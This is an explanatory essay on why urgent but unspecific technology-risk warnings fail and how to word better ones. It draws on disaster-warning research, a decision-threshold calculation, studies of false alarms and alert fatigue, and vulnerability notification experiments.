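# Why Urgent but Unspecific Warnings About Technology Risks Often Fail, and How to Word Better Ones

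## What must happen before a warning changes what an organization does

A warning is a message that harm is coming or possible, sent so that the recipient will act before the harm arrives. Weather services warn households about floods, and government agencies warn companies about vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its settings that an attacker can use. AI companies now issue warnings about their own products, and safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models, also issue warnings. Sociologists have studied how people respond to warnings since the 1950s, mostly after natural disasters and industrial accidents. Computer security researchers later began studying warnings sent to people who run insecure systems. Both fields have many cases in which an alarming message reached its recipients and little changed.

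Two properties of a warning are easy to confuse. Urgency is how strongly the wording conveys that the recipient must act soon. Specificity is how much the recipient learns about six things:

- who is at risk
- from what
- how likely the harm is
- by when
- what to do
- how to tell that the job is done

This invented message to company IT departments has plenty of urgency and almost no specificity:

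> URGENT: Attackers may be able to break into widely used remote-access software.
> All organizations should take immediate steps to protect themselves.

An administrator who reads an unspecific warning learns only that some product has a flaw. She cannot tell whether her company uses the product, or whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw or might be in a year. She could spend the afternoon on any of a dozen precautions without knowing whether it fixed the flaw.

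Emergency managers also send fire warnings that are urgent but unspecific. PreventionWeb, a UN website on disaster risk, gives "Fire approaching. Evacuate now" as an example to avoid. The rewritten version includes the names of the county fire department, the housing subdivision near the fire, the highway to take south and the mountain road the fire has blocked. It keeps the words "EVACUATE NOW". A sender can add detail without losing urgency, though the detail takes more room and more work.

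Disaster researchers usually list five contents for a warning: hazard, location, time, guidance on what to do, and source. Mileti and Peek (2000) set out that list with nuclear accidents in mind in *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, and the National Academies' 2018 review, *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems*, covers the same five topics. The six parts of specificity leave out the source because it affects whether people believe a warning, not how specific the warning is. They add likelihood and a way to tell that the job is done. The second addition is useful for technology risks because a company that has installed an update may still have an old copy of the program running on a forgotten server, whereas a family that has driven past the county line knows it has evacuated.

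Being specific does not require being certain. Mileti and Peek give the example of officials who admit they cannot say which buildings are safest, and then name the communities whose residents should stay indoors.

### The Protective Action Decision Model

The Protective Action Decision Model, by the disaster researchers Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry, is a standard account of what happens between a warning and a protective action, which is a step the recipient can take to prevent or reduce the harm. It builds on research on public response that Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen reviewed for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. Their *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (1990) covered more than 200 studies and described a rough sequence: people hear a warning, understand it, believe it, personalize it (conclude that it concerns them), then decide and respond. Throughout, they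 try to confirm the warning with other sources.

Mileti and Sorensen use "understanding" for the meaning a person attaches to a warning, which may differ from what the sender meant. One resident pictures a flood as a wall of water, another as ankle-deep runoff. The cry-wolf effect, a weaker response to new warnings because earlier ones proved false, would work by reducing belief. Warning fatigue is a weaker response caused by the number or repetition of warnings, whether or not they were true.

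*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) describes a longer sequence, with more attention to how people judge the possible actions and the people who recommend them. The recipient must first receive the message, notice it and understand its words, and any of these steps can fail on its own. When a tornado struck Saragosa, Texas, English-language radio carried the warnings, and residents listening to Spanish-language stations missed them. Some people hear every word of a warning but don't understand terms such as "millirem" and "hypocenter".

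The recipient then forms three judgments, partly from the message and partly from older beliefs. They judge how likely the threat is and what it would do to their life, property and work. They also judge whether the available actions work, what they cost, and how much time, skill and cooperation from others they take. This judgment includes efficacy, the recipient's belief that the protective action works and that they can carry it out. Finally, they judge whether the people giving advice are expert, trustworthy and responsible for protecting them.

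In the studies that Lindell and Perry reviewed, people who thought a precaution would protect them were more likely to take it. They were slightly less likely to take precautions that required more money or effort, but this difference was not statistically significant. Lindell and Perry suspect this is because most of the precautions in those studies were cheap. Taking a hospital's records system offline is expensive, so the weak effect of cost probably does not carry over to organizations.

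With these judgments in hand, the recipient works through five questions, and the parts of specificity line up with them fairly well:

1. "Is there a real threat that I need to pay attention to?" People tend to go on treating a situation as normal in the face of evidence that it isn't. A clear account of the danger helps most at this point.
2. "Do I need to take protective action?" The answer turns on who is at risk and how likely the harm is.
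3. "What can be done to achieve protection?" Senders often do badly here even when they try. Lindell and Perry mention notices about contaminated water that advise boiling it for drinking, with nothing about ice, brushing teeth or washing vegetables.
4. "What is the best method of protection?" The recipient compares the options with each other and with carrying on as usual, and ends up with a plan. For an evacuation, that means at least a destination, a route and a means of transport.
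5. "Does protective action need to be taken now?" Action uses up resources that people would rather spend elsewhere, so they wait until they are sure the threat is close. A date matters more here than a tone of alarm.

When recipients cannot answer one of these questions with a plain yes or no, they interrupt the sequence to search for information. They work out what is missing, where to get it, and whether it is worth getting now. Vague warnings do harm mainly by causing this search, since recipients usually ask someone about a vague warning rather than reject it. Lindell and Perry argue that the more of these stages a sender neglects, the more time recipients spend searching, and that the cycle can continue until it is too late to act. Disaster researchers call the search for confirmation "milling," and the National Academies report that it occurs whatever the hazard, the warning technology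 or the source.

When a warning has no deadline, people do not search hard for more information. If the sender can say only that a damaging earthquake has a 67% chance of striking within 30 years, nobody needs an answer today. People check the news now and then, and Lindell and Perry expect them to keep doing so until the disaster arrives.

Lindell and Perry note that few people go through every step of their model in order, and that a sender with extreme credibility, or with the power to compel, may get immediate compliance without explaining anything. They also acknowledge that some parts of the model have extensive support, while others have conflicting results or have hardly been tested. For example, the model predicts that experience of a hazard raises people's sense of risk, which in turn leads them to take precautions, but the few studies that tested such chains only partly confirmed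 them. The model is therefore safer to use as a checklist of places where a warning can fail than as a forecast of who will act.

### When the recipient is an organization

In a household, the person who hears a warning can usually also decide how to respond and then act. In an organization, one employee may read the warning, another may control the budget and a third may do the work, and perhaps none of them goes through every step from reading it to acting on it.

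*Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) draws on more than four years of meeting records from an Australian state health agency and the multinational company that installed security patches, updates that close vulnerabilities, on the agency's 1,500 servers. Of 232 completed tasks, 132 overran the agency's time limits. One of these, replacing an outdated web browser, was planned to take a week. The contractor raised it in late June 2018. In September a price quote was waiting for a team's approval, in October somebody still had to confirm that approval, and the task closed in May 2019. In another case, an engineer proposed a new time slot for updating a server because a backup was getting in the way, and five weeks later the business side had not replied.

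Most delays had several causes, and the researchers counted 417 instances of these causes. Poor coordination was the most common, at 24.9%, followed by late input from other teams or vendors, at 16.8%. Approvals had to pass through several teams, staff missed messages in overloaded inboxes, and people did not know whom to contact when something broke. About 54% of the delays occurred during deployment, when the organization already knew about the flaw and had a patch to install. Better wording could have done little to prevent many of these. The percentages come from two linked organizations in one sector and may be quite different elsewhere, but they are based on records kept at the time, which are more reliable than people's memories. *A Grounded Theory of the Role of Coordination* (2021), an earlier paper by the same group, also identifies coordination as a cause of delays, but it draws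 on the same two organizations, so it is not independent confirmation.

Sometimes an organization cannot tell from an advisory whether it is at risk. In interviews for *From Chaos to Consistency* (2024), three German practitioners described advisories that list a product under one name while the customer's inventory has it under another, so somebody has to match the two by hand. One of them, a service manager at a company that publishes advisories, added that customers usually lack an up-to-date inventory. Three interviews cannot establish how common these problems are, but they do show that recipients may be unable to use a warning even when it is specific about who is at risk.

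Mileti and Sorensen devote a chapter to organizations, which they treat mainly as links that pass warnings on to the public. After an explosion at a chemical plant in Taft, Louisiana, company officials did not explain the accident in terms that local officials could use, so the local officials recommended a five-mile evacuation without understanding the reason for that distance. Before the large eruption of Mount St. Helens, the US Forest Service and a lumber company disagreed over who had the authority to order people off the land where loggers were working. Mileti and Sorensen conclude that organizations respond better when they have settled such questions in advance and when their emergency tasks resemble their daily ones.

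Acting on a warning also competes with other duties. Installing a patch usually meant restarting a server, so the Australian teams needed hospitals to accept an interruption. Most of the oldest systems supported critical medical services. Employees also have competing duties of their own. Drabek (2001), in *Disaster Warning and Evacuation Responses by Private Business Employees*, interviewed 406 employees of 118 businesses that had faced one of seven disasters. Most at first denied the danger, and tension between work and family was among the best predictors of how they responded.

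The color-coded terrorism alerts that the United States introduced in 2002 were close to a trial of urgent, unspecific warnings to organizations. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), studied three periods between March 2003 and January 2004 when the government had raised the national level from yellow to orange, meaning a high risk of attack. Its questionnaires were answered by 26 of 28 federal agencies and 43 of 56 states and territories. In GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004), respondents generally said they had received no specific threat information or guidance, and they believed this made it harder to judge whether they were at risk and to choose protective measures. Many had first heard from the news that the level had been raised.

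Most federal agencies reported that they already worked at a high level of security and responded to the alert mainly by doing more of the same, such as more frequent patrols. A questionnaire cannot show whether they added little because the alert was vague or because they had little left to add. States' responses varied a good deal, and states told GAO that specific threat information was one influence on how much they did. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System*, a briefing for members of Congress, also lists vagueness first among the system's problems. GAO later noted that the Department of Homeland Security had since issued more specific warnings by sector and location.

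### How much each kind of evidence counts

Measured behavior is better evidence of a warning's effect than stated intentions. Lindell and Perry describe many people who wanted to evacuate but could not, because they had no safe route or nowhere to go. The gap between intention and action is probably wider in organizations, where the person who states the intention often does not control the money or the machines. Recipients' own reports of what they did, like the answers to GAO's questionnaire, are stronger evidence than intentions but weaker than measured behavior.

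Evidence about organizations also carries more weight here than evidence about individuals, since a household has no approval chain, and randomized comparisons carry more weight than before-and-after counts. The usual measure in computer security is the remediation rate, the share of affected systems or organizations that fixed the problem within the period measured. Suppose an agency warns the owners of 1,000 vulnerable servers and finds a month later that they have fixed 400, a remediation rate of 40%. If the owners of 1,000 similar servers who received no warning fixed 350 in the same month, the warning raised the rate by only five percentage points. Measuring that difference requires a comparison group, and random assignment makes the two groups alike. News coverage makes before-and-after counts even less reliable, because it reaches recipients whether or not the official message does,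 as it did with the orange alerts.

Each field mostly supplies its own kind of evidence:

| Field | Recipients | What researchers record | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster warnings | Mostly households | What people recall doing, some intentions | Rarely randomized; often a survey after one event |
| Patching inside organizations | Organizations | Work records, meetings, interviews | Usually none |
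| Official alerts and lists of known flaws | Organizations | Questionnaire answers, remediation rates | Mostly before and after, or listed flaws against unlisted ones |
| Notification experiments | Owners of insecure systems, many of them organizations | Scans that show who fixed the flaw | Randomized |
| Experiments on wording, such as how to state the protective action | Mostly individuals | Mostly stated intentions | Usually randomized |

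Notification experiments come closest to meeting all three standards. In these experiments, researchers tell owners of insecure systems about a flaw in randomly varied ways and measure who fixes it. Disaster research is by far the largest body of work but the weakest on organizations. Mileti and Sorensen counted about 200 publications on how the public responds to warnings, but found only a few analytical case studies and three to four dozen anecdotal histories of the organizations that run warning systems.

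When these kinds of evidence disagree, which one to rely on depends on the question. A randomized experiment on individuals is good evidence that a change of wording makes some difference, but not of how large the difference would be in a company with four layers of approval. Records from inside organizations can show exactly where the delay occurred, but without a comparison group they cannot show whether a different warning would have shortened it.

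## Deciding whether a warning is worth issuing

An organization that ignores an urgent, unspecific warning may be acting sensibly. Protective action costs money whether or not the danger is real, and recipients learn little about their own risk from a warning that could apply to almost anyone. Before issuing a warning, a sender can roughly estimate whether recipients will have enough reason to follow it.

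### The arithmetic of acting on a warning

Suppose a protective action costs C. If the danger is real and the organization does nothing, it loses L. The action averts a share r of that loss. If the probability of the danger is p, acting saves p × r × L on average, so it pays when

> p > C / (rL)

The right-hand side is the threshold. Suppose a company could rebuild its remote-access system for £200,000 and would lose £2 million if attackers broke in. If the rebuild removes the danger completely, r is 1 and the threshold is 200,000 / 2,000,000, or 10%. The company should rebuild only if it puts the chance of a break-in above 10%.

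Suppose also that 2% of companies like this one are in danger, meaning that attackers will break in if the company does nothing. With no other information, the company estimates its own risk at 2% and carries on as usual. Then it receives a warning. How far it should raise its estimate depends on how much more often companies in danger receive such a warning than safe companies do.

A vague warning about "widely used remote-access software" goes to many companies that don't use the affected product or have already updated it. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 companies are in danger, and the warning reaches 90% of those and 45% of the safe ones. Then 180 companies in danger receive it, along with 4,410 safe ones. Each company that receives the warning should raise its estimated risk from 2% to 180/4,590, or 3.9%, but would still be right to do nothing.

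Now suppose the sender names the product, the affected versions and the setting that exposes them, so that most safe companies can tell the warning doesn't apply to them. The description still matches 90% of the companies in danger, but only 9% of the safe ones. A company that matches it now has a 180/1,062, or 16.9%, chance of being in danger, and should rebuild.

| Out of 10,000 companies | Vague warning | Specific warning |
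|---|---|---|
| In danger and warned | 180 | 180 |
| Safe and warned | 4,410 | 882 |
| Risk for a warned company | 3.9% | 16.9% |
| Cost if every warned company acts | £918 million | £212 million |
| Losses that this averts | £360 million | £360 million |

The last two rows show the sender's side of the decision. If every company followed the vague warning, together they would spend £558 million more than they saved. The specific warning would leave them about £148 million better off, even though 83% of the companies that acted on it would have been safe anyway.

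The same calculation gives a rule of thumb for how selective a warning must be. With a starting risk of 2% and a threshold of 10%, companies in danger must be about 5.4 times as likely to receive the warning as safe ones, because the starting odds are 1 to 49, the threshold odds are 1 to 9, and 49/9 is about 5.4. The vague warning has a ratio of two and the specific one a ratio of ten. Stronger language does not change this ratio unless the sender reserves it for stronger evidence.

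A warning can be specific about the danger and still fail because its instructions are vague. Suppose the sender describes the flaw exactly but advises companies to "take appropriate steps to secure remote access". Some will pick a step that fixes the flaw, and others will change passwords, which doesn't fix it. If the steps they choose avert only half the loss on average, r falls to 0.5 and the threshold doubles to 20%. A company with a 16.9% risk would spend £200,000 to save about £169,000, so it does nothing. Vague instructions probably raise C as well, since staff take irrelevant precautions.

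The model also explains why people search for more information after vague warnings, as disaster researchers have observed. Suppose the company can run a check that shows for certain whether it is in danger. After the vague warning, the check has a 3.9% chance of finding a danger. Removing that danger would cost £200,000 and bring a net gain of £1.8 million, so the check is worth up to about £70,000. Few inventory checks cost that much. A sender whose evidence is too weak to justify an expensive action may therefore still have good reason to ask for a cheap one.

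Narrowing a warning also reduces the total disruption it causes, as the US National Weather Service found with tornadoes. Until 2007 it warned whole counties, which are far larger than the area a tornado damages. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under these warnings between 1996 and 2004, time worth about $2.7 billion a year. In October 2007 the service began warning only the area around the storm. The paper estimates that this would cut the warned area by 70% to 75% and save more than 160 million person-hours a year. Many people carry on as normal during a warning, so the time spent under warnings is only a rough measure of the disruption.

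### What the arithmetic leaves out

A company seldom knows its starting risk, and a sender seldom knows what share of safe organizations a message will reach. The model is therefore more useful for finding which quantity is limiting a warning's value than for computing an answer. A sender can still often make a fair guess at some of the quantities, such as the share of recipients that use the product.

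The model also assumes that whoever pays C bears L. Suppose half of the £2 million loss falls on customers whose data the attackers steal. The company then counts a loss of £1 million, and its threshold is 20%. A government agency that counts everyone's losses still has a threshold of 10%. If the probability is between 10% and 20%, the agency wants the company to act, but the company has no financial reason to do so, however good the warning. A similar problem arises inside organizations when one department pays for an outage and the loss from an attack would fall elsewhere.

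Two other simplifications can move the threshold in either direction. A £2 million loss may be more than ten times as bad as a £200,000 one if it would bankrupt the company, which is a reason to act below the threshold. But the company can also wait a week before deciding, to see whether other companies report break-ins, and sometimes that is the best choice.

People also don't weigh warnings according to the formula. In a laboratory experiment, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, had people state what they would pay for warning signals of differing accuracy. The amounts varied with accuracy, but less than theory predicts. People underweighted the cost of false alarms when the danger was rare and the cost of missed events when it was common. The researchers think many subjects did not distinguish between the two kinds of error. Most serious technology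 risks are rare in any given month, so people who ask an agency to warn them of everything may be underestimating the burden of false alarms.

*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports a larger test with 2,000 residents of the United Kingdom. Participants played ten rounds, or "seasons", and started each with 500 points, which they would lose if the climate was extreme. Before each season they saw a forecast with a stated probability, accompanied by a warning if it was 60% or higher, and said how much they would pay for full protection. They offered more when the stated probability was higher, as the model predicts, but their offers were mostly above the model's figure when there was no warning and mostly below it when there was one. Participants seem to have believed that high risks were lower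 than the stated probability, so a warning issued just above the threshold is weak in practice.

### False alarms and the cry-wolf effect

The specific warning in the example is worth obeying even though it is false 83% of the time. Its false alarm ratio, the share of issued warnings that the predicted event did not follow, is high because the danger is rare. A warning is worth acting on as long as this ratio is below one minus the threshold, or 90% here. That may not reassure a manager who has rebuilt five systems and seen no attack. If the cry-wolf effect is strong, people would respond less to repeated warnings, even ones that are worth obeying on average.

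Tornado warnings are the best place to study whether false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings, because about three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms and there are good records of both warnings and tornadoes. The evidence on this question conflicts.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado deaths and injuries between 1986 and 2004 across parts of the United States with different false alarm ratios, holding other factors constant in a statistical model. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. When the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, depending on the area and period used to calculate the ratio. The study used casualties, the outcome that matters most, but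 nobody observed whether the victims had heard a warning or what they did about it.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues completed 804 telephone interviews about what people had done during 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, each within a month of the event. People in counties with a higher false alarm ratio were less likely to have acted. They estimated that where the ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part, the simple correlations were weak, and the researchers urged caution about the result.

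*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) describes one way that warning errors may weaken people's response to later warnings. In a large regional survey, people who thought the warning system made more errors trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take protective action in a hypothetical tornado warning. The researchers also matched the answers to official records of warnings and tornadoes, and found that people's impressions of accuracy depended partly on the actual record where they lived. A 2013 conference abstract by the same team describes a census-balanced internet survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions. The evidence is weakest for the link between trust and protective action, because it rests on stated intentions.

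Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, where tornadoes kill the most people. The average respondent lived in a county where about 87% of tornado warnings were false alarms, and about 30% lived in counties where all of them were. Neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people said they had acted in response to a tornado warning. People who *believed* false alarms were more frequent were slightly more likely to report acting, and so were people who believed that alerts were accurate. The researchers call these results counterintuitive and do not claim to explain them.

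Chance is not a good explanation for the disagreement, because the margins of error in Lim and colleagues' surveys are narrow enough to rule out an effect as large as the one Trainor and colleagues report. At least part of the disagreement must come from differences between the studies, and several of these could be responsible.

One possibility is that false alarms make people slower to act without making them ignore warnings. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, 55% agreed that after a false alarm they would look for more information before deciding whether to act on the next warning, while 58% said they would be more likely to listen to it and follow directions. The same person could do both. A resident of Carnation, a town in Washington state with a history of false siren alarms, told Nautilus that at the next siren she would have felt panic but waited to work out whether it was real. A survey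 would count someone who waits five minutes before going to the basement as having taken action, but in a tornado she may still be among the casualties that Simmons and Sutter counted.

A second possible explanation is that people don't know the false alarm ratio where they live, so it cannot affect them in the way the fable suggests. Lim and colleagues' respondents estimated theirs at 39% on average, less than half the actual ratio, and their estimates did not correlate with it. In the study by Trainor and colleagues, about 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms at one or two on a ten-point scale. If the actual ratio affects behavior, it must do so without people consciously counting false alarms, perhaps through habit or through neighbors and broadcasters who react less. Places with many false alarms also differ from other places in their storms, housing and income, so the ratio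 could be a proxy for those differences, and a statistical model can only adjust for the ones it includes.

Hembach-Stunden and colleagues avoided that problem by assigning people in rotation to different forecasts. One group had an accurate system and saw false alarms in 13% of the first nine seasons. Another had a system that overstated the risk and saw them in 48%. In the tenth season everyone received an accurate forecast. Among those who got a warning, the false alarm group offered an average of 305 points for protection, about 8% less than the accurate group's 330. False alarms in the first three seasons reduced the offer about as much as those in the last three, so the effect did not fade, at least over ten seasons. It was small compared with the effect of the stated probability. Participants were playing for up to £5 on a screen, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction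 of the effect than for its size. PreventionWeb reports a cry-wolf effect in an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, which also tested stated probabilities.

Taken together, the studies suggest that the cry-wolf effect is real but usually small for individuals, and that it appears more often as delay than as refusal. None of them studied organizations, which may respond more strongly because false alarms can cost them much more. A family that shelters for half an hour in a false alarm loses very little, so even a warning that is wrong seven times in eight is worth obeying. A company that spends £200,000 on each warning loses £1 million after five false alarms. Lim and colleagues advise forecasters who are unsure whether to issue a tornado warning to issue it, which is reasonable when responding takes little time or money. Even for tornadoes, however, Simmons and Sutter estimate that false alarms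 and the length of advance warning affect casualties by about the same amount, and they conclude that the weather service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes.

Withholding warnings also has a downside. Another group in the climate experiment had a system that understated the risk and missed an extreme season in 47% of rounds. By the end, these participants offered more for protection whether or not they received a warning, and after a warning they gave less weight to the stated probability. People who have learned that an agency misses dangers may overspend in response to its minor warnings.

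### Warning fatigue

Warning fatigue can weaken responses even if every warning is true. An agency whose false alarms have made people distrust its warnings needs better evidence, while one whose recipients are tired of warnings needs to send fewer or say something new. Complaints about too many alerts usually mix the two problems. Separating them requires data on what people did, how many alerts they had received and how many of those were false.

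Data like these exist for air raid alerts in Ukraine. After Russia invaded in February 2022, the government helped develop a smartphone app that warned people of coming attacks. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, tracked the movements of 17 million mobile devices, about 60% of the connected population, before and after more than 3,000 alerts between March and September 2022. In the first months people moved quickly within minutes of an alert. By July to September the response was much weaker.

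The researchers then tested explanations other than fatigue. The devices' altitude readings showed less downward movement over time, which counts against the idea that people were sheltering underground nearby instead of running. It also seems unlikely that people were staying indoors behind two walls, as the government advised, because the response fell just as much among those who were away from home or already traveling and could not easily have done that. The most useful test for distinguishing fatigue from a cry-wolf effect split the alerts into two groups by how many recent alerts in the area had been false. The response fell by about the same amount in both groups, whereas it should have held up better where false alarms were rarer if people were learning that the alerts were unreliable.

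The amount of time people had recently spent under alert did make a difference. Early in the war, people responded alike in areas with much and little recent alert time. Later, the response fell further in areas that had spent more of the previous three weeks under alert, although the extra drop was modest. The researchers estimate that 8% to 15% of the civilian casualties in the period would not have occurred if people had kept responding as they did at the start. They also estimate that the alerts prevented casualties equal to 35% to 45% of the number recorded, so people were much safer with the system than without it, even after their response had weakened.

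Two features of this evidence limit how far it applies to technology warnings. First, the alerts were not randomly assigned, and people six months into a war may have become used to danger itself, not just to messages about it. The researchers mention this possibility but cannot separate it from fatigue. Second, the recipients were individuals deciding whether to run to a shelter, which is a different job from sorting vulnerability advisories. A security team is more exposed to fatigue in one respect, because it spends staff time reading each advisory, true or not, and so has less time for later ones.

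People responded more strongly to repeated alerts when they also received new information. The Ukrainian alerts gave only the start, end, place and type of attack, the same information as a siren. On certain days, such as Independence Day, the government also issued nationwide messages about credible intelligence on Russian plans. People responded about 50% more strongly to the ordinary alerts on those days than to similar alerts in the same period. Some of that difference may reflect anxiety about the dates themselves.

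### A standing alert: the color-coded terror warning

The color-coded alerts that GAO studied belonged to the Homeland Security Advisory System, which had five colors, from green for a low risk of terrorist attack to red for a severe one. GAO looked at the rises to orange, but a simpler problem was that the alert never ended. The national level never went below yellow, the third of the five, in the nine years before the government replaced the system in 2011.

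A warning that is always in force covers safe companies as often as companies in danger, and safe weeks as often as dangerous ones. The ratio that had to reach 5.4 in the example is therefore exactly one. For nine years, an organization that started with a 2% risk still had a 2% risk after learning that the level was yellow, so it would be a mistake to call it complacent for ignoring the warning.

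A move to orange could carry information because it was a change in level. But at first it applied to the whole country, and the lack of detail that GAO's respondents reported kept both the ratio and r low. Each orange period lasted until the government lowered the level, so an organization could not know in advance how many weeks of extra patrols it would need. That makes C hard to estimate, because the cost of a precaution paid for daily depends mostly on how long the alert lasts.

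The replacement, the National Terrorism Advisory System, dropped the colors. Its alerts describe a particular threat when the government has that information, recommend steps and carry an expiry date. The expiry date forces the sender to decide again, at a fixed time, whether the evidence still supports a warning, and it limits the burden on the recipient.

The main fault was using a single national scale for terrorism, more than using colors. *Mobile Alert and Warning in the United States and Japan*, a report on a workshop about phone alerts, mentions a participant's proposal for messages that step up through green, yellow and red. The workshop's discussion suggested that such levels may suit hazards that build over time, and noted that phone alerts also cover emergencies as different as earthquakes and missing elderly people. A flood scale can be based on river gauge readings. A single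 national scale is a poor fit for intelligence about terrorism, because two equally serious reports may concern different cities and call for different precautions.

### When to warn, repeat, update and withdraw

These rules follow partly from the studies above and partly from the arithmetic. The ones about repeating and withdrawing have the thinnest support.

A warning is worth issuing when the evidence is strong enough for a typical recipient to take at least one action it recommends. If it isn't, the sender can still narrow the audience, find out more or recommend something easier, such as checking whether a product is installed. Fear of crying wolf is rarely a good enough reason to withhold a well-founded warning about an easy precaution. If the precaution is burdensome, the sender also needs to weigh the harm from false alarms. The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) states in a briefing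 note on false alarms and near misses that a high false alarm ratio makes warnings less effective at triggering early action over time, which is a firmer claim than the tornado studies support.

Sometimes the sender has a lower threshold for acting than the recipient because much of the harm would fall on other people. The warning should then include that harm. Some recipients will act on it. Others will act only if they are required or paid to, and repeating the warning to them will mostly use up their attention.

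A warning is worth repeating when there is something new to report, or when it goes only to recipients who have not yet acted. "Attackers broke into three hospitals through this flaw yesterday" is a reason to write again. A reminder to everyone, including those who fixed the problem last week, gives most recipients another message that they don't need to act on.

A sender should update a warning whenever p, r or C changes enough to change the decision, and should put the change first. A patch release is the clearest case. Suppose a company with a 16.9% risk did nothing because the available workaround averted only half the loss. A patch that averts all of it for the same £200,000 lowers the threshold for acting from 20% to 10%. The company should now act, although the danger is no greater than before. A sender who updates only when the danger changes will miss this. Senders should also issue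 updates when the risk falls. If investigators find that only one version has the flaw, telling the owners of other versions that they can stop taking precautions saves them money, and probably helps the sender the next time it issues a warning.

Senders should withdraw a warning when the danger has passed or the evidence for it no longer holds up, using the same channel that carried the original. Trainor and colleagues note that the National Weather Service had no official way of telling the public that a tornado warning had been a false alarm, or why, so people were left to judge for themselves. About 41% of those interviewed described a false alarm as a reasonable prediction that did not come true. Another 35% described it as a warning without just cause, and a few of these thought that forecasters had lied. An explanation from the sender may persuade some of this second group that the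 warning was reasonable.

The explanation for a false alarm is sometimes embarrassing but short. On October 26, 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system misidentified a planned military explosion as a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people. *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert* describes this as the country's first public alert of its kind. *Effectiveness of wireless emergency alerts for social distancing against COVID-19 in Korea* advises governments to explain the reasons after sending a false alarm, because false alarms damage their credibility. The paper bases this advice on its review of earlier literature, not on its own test. Following it takes only a few sentences, and a sender who set an end date for the warning at the start will already have a day on which to write them.

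## Getting the warning to someone who can act on it

Even a well-founded warning has no effect until someone who can act on it reads it. Researchers can measure how often this happens for insecure websites, because anyone can check from outside whether a site still has the flaw. In one large campaign, recipients opened fewer than 6% of the reports.

### How a notification experiment works

A notification experiment has four steps:

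1. Researchers scan a large number of websites for a flaw they can recognize without breaking in, such as an outdated file with a known weakness.
2. They find a contact for each affected site and divide the sites at random into groups. Each group gets a different message, sender or channel, and a control group gets nothing.
3. They send the messages, usually followed by one or two reminders.
4. They rescan the sites for weeks, often daily, and compare the groups' remediation rates.

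Researchers usually wait for several clean scans in a row before counting a site as repaired, because a site that is briefly offline can look fixed. If a warning about one site leads an owner to fix all their sites, and some are in the control group, the warning looks less effective than it was. After the experiment, researchers normally tell the owners of the control sites about the flaw too.

The method works only for flaws that are visible from outside, and most of the sites belong to small organizations. A large company with a security team probably notices more of its mail, but it also has more people for a message to pass through.

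### Most reports go unread

Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind on 44,790 websites in January and February 2016 (*Hey, You Have a Problem*). Nearly all used WordPress, common software for building websites, and had publicly known flaws that an update would fix. The other 925 were among the world's 10,000 most popular sites, and each had its own flaws, which its owner probably did not know about.

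The researchers emailed four kinds of recipient: generic addresses at the site, such as webmaster@ and security@; the contact in WHOIS, the public register of domain names; the company hosting the site; and outside security bodies, mainly national computer emergency response teams (CERTs). They sent two reminders.

| Who received the report | WordPress sites fixed | Sites with their own flaws fixed |
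|---|---|---|
| Generic addresses | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| WHOIS contact | 26.5% | 11.4% |
| Hosting company | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| CERTs and other security bodies | 25.9% | 16.8% |
| Nobody (control group) | 23.3% | 2.2% |

Warnings raised the remediation rate for WordPress sites by only about 2.5 percentage points on average, because many owners were going to update anyway. For previously unknown flaws, the gain was about ten points. That figure is a little too high, because nine sites used the same third-party code, which its supplier fixed for all of them at once, and by chance all nine were in the warned group.

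The researchers sent 35,832 reports, each about a separate site, and counted 2,064 that were opened, or 5.8%. About 40% of the opened reports led to a fix. That is about 2.3% of all the reports sent, close to the gain on the WordPress sites. Even if every reader had fixed the flaw, the gain could hardly have exceeded six percentage points. Better wording inside the reports could therefore have achieved very little, because so few people opened them.

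Many of the warnings could not be delivered. For half of the WordPress sites in the generic-address group, every message bounced. About a fifth of the sites in the WHOIS group had no email address in their WHOIS records, and mail servers rejected the messages to 562 sites as spam.

*Didn't You Hear Me?*, a follow-up study of more than 24,000 sites by Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, looked more closely at where recipients drop out. Some of the emails contained an image that loaded from the researchers' server, which showed when somebody opened the message. Among 1,548 sites that had accidentally left their source code open to download, recipients at 490 opened the email, 129 of those viewed the full report, and 96 of the 129 fixed the problem. For 2,370 outdated WordPress sites, the figures were 642, 96 and 32. Some mail programs block images, so the numbers who opened the email are minimums.

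Spam filters probably caused much of the loss. Recipients whose mail Google handled opened about 10% of the messages, compared with 45% for Microsoft and 37% for other providers. The researchers tried six versions of the email, including one with a digital signature to prove who had sent it and a friendly one that only asked for the right contact. None was significantly better than all the others.

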